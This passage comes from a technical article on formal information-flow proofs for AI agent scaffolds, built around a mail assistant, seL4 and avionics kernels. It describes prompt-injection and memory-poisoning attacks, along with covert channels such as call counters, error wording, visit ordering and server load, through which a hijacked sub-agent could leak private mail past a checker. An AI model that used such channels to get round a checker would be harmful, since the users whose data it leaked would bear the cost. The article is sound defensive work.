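*LLM-42* (2026) adds that these differences come from how the server performs a request's own sums, not from the numbers in other requests. So WEB's answer may depend on how busy the server is, but not directly on the text in MAIL's prompt. If both domains use the same server, though, an attacker who controlled MAIL could in principle signal to WEB by sending many requests or none.

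Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define a guarantee that two requests to a server with the same prompt and initial sampler state will produce identical results for as far as both have run, whatever else the server is doing. This amounts to noninterference between requests, except that it ignores timing. They tested the deterministic modes of the inference servers vLLM and SGLang. With Gemma3-4B, all four configurations produced mismatches. In tests where a later request reused a cache filled by an earlier one, between 9 and 13 of 14 comparisons matched. Their own server, also called Vosti, has a formally verified design and matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

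A proof about information flow doesn't need reproducible answers. Other people's requests change the load on a server, but they don't depend on the user's mail, so their effect can count as part of *r*. The effect of load that MAIL controls cannot count as part of *r*, so a developer who calls a commercial model has to either assume that this effect on WEB is negligible or run the two models on separate servers.

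### What a refinement proof can use

The function F(*c*, *r*) is the easiest of the three representations to combine with refinement. Nondeterministic choice is subject to the refinement paradox, because an implementation may resolve the choice by copying a secret. A distribution avoids this if refinement also preserves probabilities, but then the proof has to track them at every step.

The function's random input can be part of the action's name. WEB has a separate model-call action, *call*(*r*), for each possible value *r* of that input. Each action then has exactly one result, so the unwinding conditions and Sun and colleagues' six refinement conditions apply without change. The mail assistant's actions *thursday* and *friday* are likewise named after the outcome of a call.

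Such a proof also gives probabilistic noninterference. Suppose CHECK releases nothing and the mail doesn't influence when WEB acts. TA-security then makes WEB's history a function *g* of its own random inputs, *r*_WEB. The probability of a history *v* is

P(*v*) = the total probability of all *r*_WEB for which *g*(*r*_WEB) = *v*.

Nothing on the right depends on the mail, so the distribution is the same whatever the mail contains. If CHECK does release something, WEB's history may also depend on the information the policy permitted CHECK to have. Sub-agents gain no extra information by pooling their histories, because the machine is deterministic once the random inputs are fixed.

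Naming the random input also protects values that a private domain generates at random. Engelhardt and colleagues' definitions protect actions but not random results such as newly generated keys, and the researchers leave protecting those results as an open problem. In this representation, two runs in which MAIL generates different passwords contain different MAIL actions, so the runs must look the same to WEB unless there is a release.

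The method rejects some harmless systems. If nobody sees the random bit *x*, publishing *x* ⊕ *y* reveals nothing about *y*, because the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *y* is. But for any fixed *x*, the published bit changes with *y*, so the proof fails. Encryption of this kind has to go through a release point, as it does in Rushby's network controller. This restriction matters little for an agent, because its model isn't used for encryption.

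### Everything in the prompt counts as known

Nobody can write down a useful formula for F, so the proof has to work for every possible F. One possible F copies the most sensitive line of the prompt into its answer. The proof must therefore treat everything in the model's context as available to the domain that runs the model. An instruction to keep something secret doesn't help, because it only adds text to *c*.

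LLMbda also gives each response at least the label of its whole conversation, even if the response is code that the agent then runs.

This makes the proof for a model call short. If two states look alike to WEB, they contain the same context *c* for WEB's model. The action *call*(*r*) supplies the same random input *r* in both, so F(*c*, *r*) is also the same for any F. This establishes weak step consistency for WEB's own view. For local respect, the scaffold's developers have to show that a call by MAIL changes nothing in WEB's context.

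Neither step requires the model to follow instructions or resist prompt injection, because anything MAIL's model returns in response to a hostile email is still one of MAIL's actions. Garby and colleagues' main theorem also makes no assumptions about what a response contains, though it does not cover information leaked by whether a program finishes.

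## A small agent scaffold worked through by hand

The theorems covered so far are enough to take the mail assistant most of the way from design to running code. The example below is only an illustration that applies published results to an invented system, and nobody has checked it with a proof assistant.

### A design that includes the prompts

This version adds the models' prompts, which the two-slot design left out. The slot *inbox* holds the whole prompt of MAIL's model, and *page* holds the conversation of WEB's model, including the user's request and any text from websites. Van der Meyden lets a designer give each action its own lists of locations it may read and write. A domain's lists then contain everything its actions may read or write. This suits a scaffold because each kind of tool call or model call becomes one row of a table.

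| Action | Domain | Effect | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *arrive(e)* | MAIL | adds the email *e* | – | *inbox* |
| *propose(r)* | MAIL | runs MAIL's model and stores its answer | *inbox* | *draft* |
| *release* | CHECK | copies the draft if it is a day of the week | *draft* | *outgoing* |
| *ask* | WEB | passes WEB's latest question to MAIL | *page* | *inbox* |
| *fetch(p)* | WEB | adds the text *p* from the user or a website | – | *page* |
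| *book(r)* | WEB | runs WEB's model and sends its web request | *page*, *outgoing* | *page* |

As before, *r* stands for a model's random input. The email is part of the action's name too, so the proof covers any email.

Two states look alike to a domain if the slots it may read have the same contents. These are *inbox* for MAIL, *draft* for CHECK, and *page* and *outgoing* for WEB. The unwinding conditions then hold for these reasons:

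- **Output consistency.** Each domain observes exactly the slots it may read.
- **Local respect.** The only forbidden pair is MAIL to WEB. MAIL's actions change *inbox* and *draft*, and WEB can read neither.
- **Weak step consistency.** When MAIL performs *propose(r)*, the condition assumes that the two states look alike to MAIL as well as to CHECK. MAIL's model therefore gets the same prompt and the same *r* in both, and CHECK sees the same new draft. When CHECK performs *release*, the drafts agree, so WEB sees the same day. The action *ask* adds the same question to the same inbox. The other three actions change only slots that their own domain reads, and they start from the same contents.

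The design is therefore TA-secure whatever the two models do.

### When one action takes several steps

The code carries out *propose* in several steps. The scaffold copies the inbox into a request, waits several seconds for the model, checks the format of the answer and writes it to *draft*. If an email arrives during the wait, the new draft reflects the old inbox, whereas *propose(r)* in the design would use the updated inbox. No step of the code matches the design's action, so the simulation that Sun and colleagues require fails, even though nothing has leaked.

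Here the design has to add a slot *working*, which only MAIL reads and writes, and an action *load* that copies *inbox* into it. If *propose(r)* reads *working* instead of *inbox*, emails that arrive after *load* no longer affect the draft. The code's copying step matches *load*, the step that writes the draft matches *propose(r)*, and the waiting and format check are silent steps.

### Rejections, counters, retries and logs

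Suppose MAIL's model proposes "Thursday, after my scan", which is not a day of the week. A programmer might test the draft as soon as MAIL writes it and put an error message in *page* so that WEB can ask again. But then a step by MAIL changes what WEB sees, so local respect fails. The programmer can fix this by having CHECK test the draft during *release* and write the error itself. The same message then goes from CHECK to WEB, which the policy permits.

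The wording of the error matters, although none of the unwinding conditions covers it. An error that quotes the rejected draft reveals the scan. A fixed error adds an eighth outcome to the seven days, which gives the limit of 3 bits per release worked out earlier. *APPA* (2026), a design for information-flow control in agents, replaces refusals with remedies that let the agent continue, such as a prerequisite step or a trusted transformation of the data. If CHECK could choose among four remedies instead of one fixed error, it would have 11 possible outcomes, and each release could carry log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits.

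Next, the scaffold limits the assistant to 100 model calls per task and tells each model how many remain. MAIL's calls lower the number that WEB sees, so local respect fails again. Hiding the number from WEB restores local respect but violates weak step consistency. A state with one call left and a state with none can then look the same to WEB, but when WEB performs *book(r)*, its request goes out in the first state and the scaffold refuses it in the second. WEB can therefore work out how many calls MAIL has made by calling until it gets a refusal. MAIL and WEB need separate limits, such as 60 calls for MAIL and 40 for WEB.

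If MAIL's model returns a malformed answer, the scaffold may retry, making up to three calls in all, without changing anything WEB can observe. But suppose *release* also copies the attempt number into *outgoing*, to help engineers trace problems, and CHECK cannot read that number. This violates weak step consistency, because WEB can now distinguish two states after *release* that looked the same to both CHECK and WEB before it, with the same draft but different attempt numbers.

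Since MAIL may send to CHECK, the developer could allow this flow by adding the number to CHECK's read list, and the conditions would then hold. But an attacker who controlled MAIL could choose how often to fail, and each release would have 3 × 7 + 1 = 22 possible outcomes, or about 4.5 bits. It is better to leave the number out of the message, since the restaurant has no use for it.

All three domains append lines to a log, which van der Meyden's conditions allow as long as none of them can read it. Suppose that after a failed web request, the scaffold puts the last few log lines into WEB's prompt to help the model recover. The log is then on MAIL's write list and WEB's read list, and local respect fails. The developer can hide the log by making it a domain that receives from the other three and sends to none. The append operation must also not return the line's number, because WEB could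 use it to count the lines the other domains had written.

The avionics standard that Sun and colleagues studied had another flaw that a scaffold could easily share. Programs specified which port to use, but the standard did not require a check that the port belonged to the caller, so a program could guess another program's port and use it. Sun and colleagues added an ownership check and proved the revised mechanism secure. In a scaffold with a general tool *write(slot, text)*, the same flaw would let MAIL name *outgoing* and bypass CHECK.

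### When hiding information is safe

Hiding information from a domain preserves P-, TA- and IP-security but can break TO- and ITO-security. Van der Meyden formalizes this hiding as a reduced system with the same actions, in which no domain can tell apart two runs that it could not tell apart before. The record ta(α, *u*) depends only on the actions and the policy, so hiding an observation reduces what the domain learns without changing what it is permitted to learn.

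Under TO- and ITO-security, the permitted information shrinks when the sender observes less. Suppose the developer did admit the attempt number, but later hid it from CHECK and left it in the outgoing message. If MAIL produces "Thursday" on its first attempt in one run and on its second in another, CHECK's view is now the same in both runs, and so is WEB's TO record. But WEB observes a 1 in the first run and a 2 in the second, so the scaffold is no longer TO-secure, though it is TA-secure.

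Van der Meyden also shows that hiding preserves all five definitions if each domain's full history still distinguishes every pair of runs it distinguished before. For example, suppose a reviewer has a panel showing the latest result from each of its tools. Showing only the result of its most recent tool call would be safe if those results change only when the reviewer calls a tool, because the reviewer's history would still contain the earlier results.

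### Splitting MAIL in two

Developers often break one agent into several. Van der Meyden calls a set of domains together with its policy an architecture, and his refinement theorem covers this kind of split. A detailed architecture refines a simpler one if a mapping *r* assigns each detailed domain to a domain of the simpler architecture, so that:

- every simple domain has at least one part;
- whenever the detailed policy lets *u* send to *v*, the simple policy lets *r(u)* send to *r(v)*.

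We can regroup any system that satisfies the detailed architecture by assigning each action to the simple domain that contains its original domain, and letting each simple domain observe everything its parts observe. The regrouped system then satisfies the simple architecture. This theorem holds for P-, TO-, ITO-, TA- and IP-security.

When the detailed system has unwinding relations, the proof is short. Let two states look alike to a group if they look alike to each of its parts. If one group may not send to another, then no part of the first may send to any part of the second. The first group's actions therefore don't change how the state looks to any part of the second, so local respect holds. Weak step consistency also holds. Two states that look alike to the whole acting group look alike to the part that acts, so the condition for the parts gives the condition for the group.

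MAIL can be split into READER, which opens emails, and SUMMARISER, which writes the draft:

| From | to READER | to SUMMARISER | to CHECK | to WEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| READER | – | yes | **no** | **no** |
| SUMMARISER | yes | – | yes | **no** |
| CHECK | **no** | yes | – | yes |
| WEB | **no** | yes | yes | – |

If READER and SUMMARISER both map to MAIL, every "yes" corresponds to a permitted flow in the original policy or to a flow within MAIL. A scaffold that satisfies this table therefore satisfies the original policy without a separate proof. The table is stricter than the original policy because a hostile email that takes over READER can reach CHECK only through SUMMARISER.

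The design in *AgentSys* (2026) narrows that route further. Before any tool output arrives, the main agent declares the fields and types it will accept, and the raw output stays in an isolated subtask. SUMMARISER could likewise declare in advance that it accepts only a day of the week from READER.

If the developer also split WEB into a browsing agent and a booking agent, the theorem implies that the two could combine their observations without learning anything the policy hides from WEB.

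### A memory store that MAIL writes and WEB reads

In an agent memory of the kind that *MemLineage* (2026) describes, a search step selects a limited number of stored entries for the next prompt. Suppose MAIL saves notes about the user in such a store, and the store supplies WEB with notes that match its queries. The detailed policy then needs the flows MAIL to MEMORY and MEMORY to WEB. MEMORY could in principle belong to any of the three original domains:

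| MEMORY is part of | MAIL to MEMORY becomes | MEMORY to WEB becomes | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | a flow within MAIL | MAIL to WEB | no |
| WEB | MAIL to WEB | a flow within WEB | no |
| CHECK | MAIL to CHECK | CHECK to WEB | yes |

Only mapping the store to CHECK works. The refinement theorem then applies, and the assistant counts as TA-secure even if the store gives WEB every note that MAIL has written. The developer has added a convenience feature that acts as a second release point and checks nothing. If the store is a file that WEB's tools open directly, even this mapping is unavailable, because the file is on MAIL's write list and WEB's read list.

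The developer can avoid this by splitting the store into a private part that belongs to MAIL and a public part that belongs to WEB. MAIL may read both because WEB may send to MAIL, but a note by MAIL can enter the public part only through CHECK.

The partition has to come before the search. If the store ranks all entries together, keeps the best ten and then removes the private ones, WEB will get fewer than ten results whenever private notes match its query well. The order of the public notes can also leak information about the private ones. BM25, a keyword-ranking formula that *MemLineage* mentions as one option, gives more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, so private notes can change how the public ones rank.

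A read list must also include anything the scaffold displays without a request. *PerMIT* (2026), which gives machine-checked proofs about agent memory, separates the interface for effects from the interface for information. Its tool-using model can reach memory only through a fixed set of operations, but part of what those operations return is already in the model's view. In the mail assistant, if WEB's prompt included a list of note titles, those titles would belong on WEB's read list even if WEB never opened a note.

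*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studies a memory attack in which a hostile email plants an entry in one session and a harmless question retrieves it in a later one. The defence permanently labels each entry when the agent writes it. The paper proves that once a session has retrieved a tainted entry, hostile emails cannot cause a successful call to any tool that sends data out. This is stricter than a partition with a release point, because such a session cannot send anything out.

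A more precise policy would expose the unchecked store. *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (Chong and van der Meyden, 2014) attaches functions to permitted flows to limit what may pass. For the flow from CHECK to WEB, the function could allow only a day of the week. Anything the developer counted as part of CHECK would have to obey the same limit, and a store of free-text notes would violate it. Proving that a system satisfies such a policy requires a static check of the read and write lists and a local proof about each trusted component. In the mail assistant, only CHECK needs a local proof.

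### Sub-agents started during a run

The theorems assume a fixed set of domains, but a scaffold starts sub-agents as it needs them. If each sub-agent has the same permissions as the agent that started it, the developer can reserve slots in advance, such as MAIL-1 to MAIL-20, and map them all to MAIL. Starting a sub-agent is then an ordinary action that fills an empty slot, and the policy never changes. MAIL and WEB need separate pools of slots for the same reason that they need separate limits on model calls.

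Starting a sub-agent also sends it a message, its prompt. If MAIL starts a sub-agent to look up restaurants, that sub-agent belongs to WEB, because it sends requests to outside sites. The prompt would otherwise flow directly from MAIL to WEB, so it has to go through CHECK. WEB may freely start a sub-agent that reads mail, but the answer has to come back through CHECK. *APPA* uses a related arrangement, in which a child branch reads untrusted material and can return only data of a bounded shape.

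The scaffold must also empty a place before reusing it. Leslie's *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference* describes a web server with separate processes for classified and unclassified requests. To upgrade the classified process, an administrator uses a configuration task that copies the old process's state into the new one. The administrator then removes the task's permission to read classified data, but the task still holds what it has read. If it later helps upgrade the unclassified process, classified data can leak. The same could happen in a scaffold if one helper model condensed MAIL's long conversation and then condensed WEB's with MAIL's still in its prompt.

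### Permissions that change

Leslie lets the policy depend on the state of the system. If A may send to B in the morning and B may send to C in the afternoon, A's data can reach C even though the policy never allowed both flows at once. Similarly, if a user lets MAIL send one message directly to WEB, that message may carry anything MAIL read before the user gave permission.

Leslie keeps Rushby's three unwinding conditions but applies local respect to the policy in force at each state. Leslie also adds a fourth condition, policy respect, which requires that if two states look alike to a domain, the same domains are allowed to send to it in both.

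A fourth sub-agent shows why this is needed. The scaffold permits CALENDAR to send to WEB only until MAIL finds a confidential email. MAIL may not send to CALENDAR or WEB. When a calendar entry reaches WEB, WEB learns that MAIL has not yet found a confidential email, which the policy was supposed to hide. *Noninterference with Local Policies* (Eggert, Schnoor and Wilke, 2012) analyses a system with this structure and calls such a permission useless, because no information can flow under it without breaking another rule.

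They also found that the leaky system satisfies Leslie's definition of security, which compares each run with a purged run. The purge deletes MAIL's discovery but still applies the policy that resulted from it, so it deletes CALENDAR's message too. The purged run is then empty, and WEB sees nothing in either run. Leslie's unwinding conditions would still catch the leak. By local respect, the states before and after the discovery look alike to WEB, but CALENDAR may send to WEB in only one of them, so policy respect fails.

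*Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, which extends TA-security to changing policies, traces the difficulty to two ways of reading a policy. On the permissive reading, whatever WEB learns from CALENDAR's message is acceptable because CALENDAR had permission. On the prohibitive reading, the system is insecure because nothing about MAIL may reach WEB. The prohibitive reading is safer for private mail, and it makes the policy equivalent to one in which CALENDAR may never send to WEB.

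The two readings agree if the sender and receiver can always tell whether the permission is in force by combining what they are permitted to know. An agent that loses its own right to send after reading a secret meets this requirement, because the sender knows what it has read. The requirement can fail when what one sub-agent reads changes another sub-agent's permissions.

A simple way to meet the requirement is to have a separate domain, SETTINGS, make all policy changes and to let it send to every other domain. Every domain may then know the current policy. MAIL must not send to SETTINGS, or SETTINGS becomes another release point. If a user changes a permission because of an email, that change is a release, and the developer should treat it as one.

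Clear permissions also make automatic checking easier. Eggert and colleagues show that deciding whether a finite system satisfies a version of IP-security under changing policies is NP-complete, so the known methods can become infeasible as the number of domains grows. If every domain is always allowed to know who can send to it, the check takes only polynomial time.

### What a developer would have to prove

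For a scaffold like this one, the developer would have to establish the following:

1. The list of slots is complete. It includes every prompt, error message, counter, log, cache and memory index through which one domain could affect what another sees.
2. Each tool call and model call reads and writes only the slots in its row of the table, even when the caller supplies the slot's name.
3. A slot's new value depends only on its old value and on slots that the acting domain may read. This applies to refusals as well as successful calls.
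4. No part of MAIL can write to a slot that any part of WEB can read.
5. Each step of the code either is invisible to every domain or matches an action by the same domain in the design.
6. Every sub-agent and memory store maps to a domain of the design without creating a forbidden flow, and every reused place starts empty.
7. Everything that maps to CHECK obeys a stated limit on what it releases and how often. If CHECK is supposed to inspect what leaves, it sees all of it first.
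8. Only SETTINGS changes permissions, and MAIL cannot influence it.
9. A model's answer depends only on its prompt and random input, and private data influences neither the random input nor which domain acts next. With a commercial model, part of this remains an assumption.

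## Machine-checked proofs for operating-system kernels

Operating-system developers have already dealt with much of this list. The kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, gives programs memory and processor time and carries messages between them. If some programs must not exchange data, the kernel's developers also have to find every shared location, show that each operation stays within its limits, and connect the design to the code.

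The most complete precedent is seL4, a small general-purpose kernel. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of intransitive noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C and checked the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. Earlier kernel proofs covered hand-written models, with only informal arguments connecting them to the code.

### What the theorem states

seL4 can divide a computer into partitions, which correspond to domains. A partition may hold a single program or a whole copy of Linux. Programs can use an object, such as a memory page, only through a capability, which is an unforgeable reference with access rights attached. A startup program hands out the capabilities and then deletes itself. The theorem covers everything after that.

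The capabilities determine the policy. For each partition, Murray and colleagues collect everything it can read, including anything the kernel reads on its behalf and reveals in the result of a call. Partition A may send to partition B if A can affect anything in B's collection. This is Rushby's condition on read and write lists, which they use to calculate the policy.

The property they proved is called nonleakage. Let *s* and *t* be two reachable states, *p* a partition and *n* a number of steps. As before, *sources* is the set of partitions from which a permitted chain of effects can reach *p* during those steps. Nonleakage requires that:

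if *s* and *t* look alike to the scheduler and to every partition in sources(*n*, *s*, *p*), then the states reached from them after *n* steps look alike to *p*.

Suppose MAIL, CHECK and WEB each have a partition. If MAIL runs and then WEB runs, but CHECK does not, MAIL is not in the *sources* set for WEB, so WEB's observations must not depend on the contents of the inbox. If CHECK runs between them, MAIL is in the set, and WEB's observations may depend on the inbox.

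IP-security compares a run with a shortened copy of itself. Nonleakage compares two runs of equal length that start with different private contents, so it doesn't require the kernel to hide that a partition has had a turn. seL4 doesn't need to hide this, because its partitions take turns on a fixed schedule that all of them may know. In their earlier paper on the method, Murray and colleagues asked whether the kernel also satisfies an equivalent of TA-security, but did not settle the question.

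Nonleakage is equivalent to a condition on single steps, which resembles weak step consistency but also requires the two states to look the same to the scheduler. An earlier proof about seL4 shows that a step leaves partition *p*'s part of the state unchanged if the running partition is not allowed to send to *p*. If the running partition is allowed to send to *p*, the kernel must read only data that it is allowed to reveal to *p*.

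One-way messages were among the hardest cases. To deliver a message, the kernel must inspect the receiver's endpoint, but the sender must not learn the endpoint's state. Murray and colleagues considered every possible endpoint state and proved that the sender sees the same result in each. The "queue full" error in Sun and colleagues' faulty message queue violates this requirement.

### From the specification to the C code

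A 2009 proof had already shown that the seL4 kernel's C code refines an abstract specification. Because refinement preserves nonleakage, Murray and colleagues could prove nonleakage for the specification and transfer the result to the code.

They first had to settle the specification's visible open choices, some of which the C code resolved by reading kernel memory that the specification left out. They then repaired the earlier proofs to match.

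| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Proof that the C code refines the specification | about 25 person-years |
| Proof that programs change only what they are authorised to change | 10 person-months |
| New scheduler | about 2 person-months |
| Removing open choices from the specification | about 23 person-months |
| Information-flow proof | about 26 person-months |

The last three rows add up to 51 person-months, or a little over four person-years. Murray and colleagues estimate that proving information-flow security directly on the C code would have taken more than 25 person-years. Scaffold developers would usually have no correctness proof to build on, so they would first have to write one, which is the largest part of the work.

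### What the proof takes for granted

The 2013 proof assumes that the compiler, linker, hardware, boot code and 450 lines of assembly code work correctly. It also assumes that partitions cannot communicate through an external device and that direct memory access is off. Direct memory access lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor, so the device could bypass the kernel's controls. The proof does not cover timing channels.

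Other assumptions concern how the startup program sets up the system. Murray and colleagues found that some kernel features would carry information between partitions in directions the policy might forbid. The last column gives a possible equivalent in a scaffold.

| Feature | Problem between partitions | Restriction | In a scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device interrupts | The kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's | Only the timer interrupt is on, and programs must poll their devices | Waking a sub-agent when another's tool call finishes |
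| Deleting an object with its last capability | The effect reveals whether another partition still holds a capability | An extra copy that nobody can reach keeps the object alive | Deleting a shared folder when the last sub-agent closes it |
| Messages for which the sender waits | The sender learns about the receiver | The policy must allow both directions | A sub-agent that waits for another to accept its request |
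| Passing on capabilities | A partition could gain access that the policy does not give it | No transfers between partitions | Giving another sub-agent a login token |

Early work on the proof revealed the deletion channel, which nobody had explicitly considered before. The repair also prevents partitions from destroying the links between them, since destroying a one-way link would send a signal in both directions.

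Nearly all of these features remain available inside a partition. In an agent, MAIL could then start sub-agents and give them tools freely within its own partition, but its links to CHECK and WEB would stay fixed.

### A scheduler that no partition can influence

When a program makes a system call, the kernel has to look up which partition is running. That information belongs to the scheduler, so the proof treats the scheduler as a domain too. A partition notices when it gets a turn, which means the scheduler must be allowed to send to every partition. If a partition could also send to the scheduler, it would have a permitted route to all the others. Murray and colleagues therefore require, for every domain *d*:

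- the scheduler may send to *d*;
- *d* may send to the scheduler only if *d* is the scheduler itself.

An unsafe scheduler might run a public program only when a private one has nothing to do. seL4's original scheduler also leaked information through its decisions, according to *Verified information flow security*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. The new scheduler gives partitions turns of fixed length in a fixed order. Within a turn, it chooses among that partition's threads by priority. If none is ready, the processor idles until the turn ends.

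The condition requires that the scheduler's next choice depend only on the scheduler's earlier state, which includes the timer, and not on what partitions contain or do.

### An orchestrator that reads private text

In many scaffolds, an orchestrator model reads the results so far and picks the next sub-agent. Suppose an orchestrator reads MAIL's private notes and then chooses among four sub-agents that each contact a different website. Ten choices allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, enough to identify any six-digit login code. A company that owned all four sites could read the code from the order of the visits, even if every request was otherwise harmless. The instructions for choosing that order could come from a hostile email.

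The scheduler condition forbids this design. The orchestrator could instead fix the order using only the user's request, before any sub-agent reads private data. For the mail assistant, the order would be MAIL, CHECK, WEB. WEB would get its turn even if MAIL found no day, although it could do nothing in that turn. A fixed order is simple for a restaurant booking but wasteful for a long task whose next step depends on the mail's contents.

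Developers can recover some flexibility by making choices inside a domain, as seL4's scheduler does with threads. An orchestrator that belongs to MAIL may choose freely among MAIL's sub-agents, because WEB can't observe which of them ran. Domains still have to take turns in a fixed order.

If private text must determine whether WEB runs, the choice is a release and should go through CHECK. The orchestrator would propose the next sub-agent and CHECK would start it. If the orchestrator could start WEB directly, the scaffold would have a second release point, however carefully CHECK inspected the messages. The developer can limit the leak, as with any release from a fixed set of answers, by limiting the number of options and how many times the choice is made.

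### Several processor cores and an auction

seL4's proof covers a single processor core, but a scaffold often runs sub-agents in parallel. Sun and colleagues used their refinement method on ARINC 653, an avionics standard for operating systems that keep aircraft programs in separate partitions. They studied the multicore version, published in 2019.

Engineers fix the system's configuration when they build it, including which core runs each partition and which channels connect the partitions. One partition may send to another only if a channel runs from the first to the second. Each core has its own scheduler, which may send to the partitions on that core but may not receive from any other domain.

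The standard has both flaws described earlier, the "queue full" error and the unchecked port numbers, and researchers had already reported both in the single-core version. The first arises because the standard returns NOT_AVAILABLE or TIMED_OUT when a queue is full and NO_ERROR otherwise. Sun and colleagues' repaired version silently discards messages that don't fit and checks that a port belongs to the caller.

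Sun and colleagues proved the repaired version secure in four weeks. The model of the implementation has 260 lines, and the simulation proof has 848. The proof covers only four operations, which initialise a core, schedule a partition, and send and receive messages. They translated these by hand from the standard's pseudocode and English text, so the theorem applies to the design, not to any particular aircraft's code. seL4's proof covers real code but, unlike this one, only a single core. A scaffold with parallel sub-agents would need a proof that covers both real code and parallel execution.

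In the paper's second case study, a sealed-bid auction, the server logs all bids in case of a dispute, and the proof shows that bidders can't observe the log. The paper's overview says that bidders learn only who made the highest bid, but in the formal model the published result is the highest bid itself, which includes the amount. A developer who relied on the overview would wrongly think the theorem protected the winning price.

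### How far seL4's proofs reach today

The seL4 proofs now cover more processors than they did in 2013. The table combines information from seL4's *Verified Configurations*, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. "Confidentiality" here refers to the information-flow proof.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Confidentiality | Proof reaches compiled code |
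|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes, in one configuration | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes, since mid-2026 | not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | no | not listed |

The last column matters because a compiler can introduce its own errors. Heiser (2026) notes that the GCC compiler has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, is likely to have bugs, and may interpret C differently from the proofs. According to Trustworthy Systems, an automatic tool now verifies GCC's output for seL4 at moderate optimisation levels, so the proofs no longer assume that the compiler and linker are correct.

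The verified configurations also all exclude the boot process and the hardware that restricts direct memory access by devices. A 2024 status overview from seL4's developers describes the proofs as single-core and lists a verified multicore version among their plans. So if an agent ran on seL4 on an ordinary multicore x86 server, no information-flow proof would cover the kernel.

The seL4 code outside the proofs has needed security fixes. For version 17.0.0, released in 2026, developers audited unverified configurations and the unproved parts of verified ones. The seL4 Foundation said the release contained security-relevant changes and thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the issues.

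### What carries over to a scaffold

The most useful idea for agents is that the proof represents a program as an unknown function of the registers and memory it can read. Murray and colleagues assume that all user programs are malicious, work together and were written with knowledge of the entire system's code. A scaffold proof can also represent a model as an unknown function, F(*c*, *r*), of its prompt and random input.

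A developer could also run the scaffold on the kernel, with MAIL, CHECK and WEB in separate partitions. MAIL would write its draft to a memory page that CHECK can read, and CHECK would write the day to a page that WEB can read. Even if a malicious email compromised all the software in MAIL's partition, including its copy of Linux, the kernel would prevent that software from writing to WEB's memory. The developer would still have to prove that CHECK releases only a day of the week, but CHECK could be a very small program.

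The network is harder to fit into this arrangement. MAIL has to reach a mail server and usually a commercial model. If it could contact any other address, it could send data out without going through CHECK, so something outside MAIL's control would have to restrict its connections. Network cards normally use direct memory access, which the proof assumes is off. If MAIL and WEB call the same model provider, they might also communicate through it, which the proof assumes they cannot do.

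Many scaffolds instead run all their domains in one process, so the hardware doesn't separate MAIL's data from WEB's, and any function may be able to reach both. A proof that each domain keeps to its read and write lists would then have to cover the language runtime and every library in the process.

### Covering the runtime and its libraries

CPython, Python's standard runtime, shows how large this task is. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate its functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The agents wrote 613,318 lines of Lean and proved 18,898 theorems and lemmas, but only 16% of CPython has been translated, tested, proved and accepted by a second agent. The figure is 10% for the interpreter core and 9% for the standard library.

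The evidence that these copies match the real interpreter also comes from tests on tens of thousands of inputs, not from a refinement proof. A theorem about a copy might therefore not hold for the C code on an untested input. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. In a single-process scaffold, memory corruption could let MAIL's code change WEB's data even if the read and write lists are correct.

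Proofs about compiled libraries have advanced further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, programs that feed a library many inputs to try to make it fail. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that the specifications hold for every input up to 64 MB.

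Claude proved that a program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The guarantee applies to 239 fuzz-test entry points, in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. People could hardly write proofs this long by hand, but a proof checker can check them without anyone reading them. seL4's correctness proof took 25 person-years, so using AI to write proofs could make more verification feasible for a scaffold's developers.

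These are safety properties, however, so they don't rule out leaks. Suppose a library keeps its last error message in a variable that all callers share. If a call from MAIL puts a line from a private email into that message and WEB then reads the last error, WEB receives private text without any memory error or crash. Memory safety helps an information-flow proof by ruling out stray writes, but the proof still has to account for state that domains share on purpose.

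The x86 gap is also narrowing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a Linux process running a complete x86 program, including the standard C library. The proof applies to the machine code, so it doesn't depend on a correct compiler. The project combines frontier models with guidance from human experts.

Verifying a complete Python process for information flow would still take much more work than separating the domains and verifying CHECK. A developer could write CHECK in a small language, or use a runtime designed for verification. According to OpenNET, Claude has also written a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python, for use with the verification tool Verus.

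AI models are taking over more of the proof writing, and *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, formal models and assumptions. This was already partly true of seL4, where nearly half of the 51 person-months went into making the specification more precise. The mail assistant's developer would still have to decide what WEB can observe, and a proof checker would not detect the mistake if they forgot the shared error message.

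## Proofs about software that runs AI agents

Most formal work on agents checks one run at a time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and defines a safety property as a formula that a single plan either satisfies or breaks, such as the rule that an agent must authenticate before it reads data. Such properties are trace properties in Clarkson and Schneider's sense, so they can't express noninterference, which is defined by comparing runs.

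A smaller group of systems tracks where data goes, and some of them come with proofs. For each one, a developer needs to know what policy it enforces, what the observer can see, what has been proved, and whether the proof covers the program that runs.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

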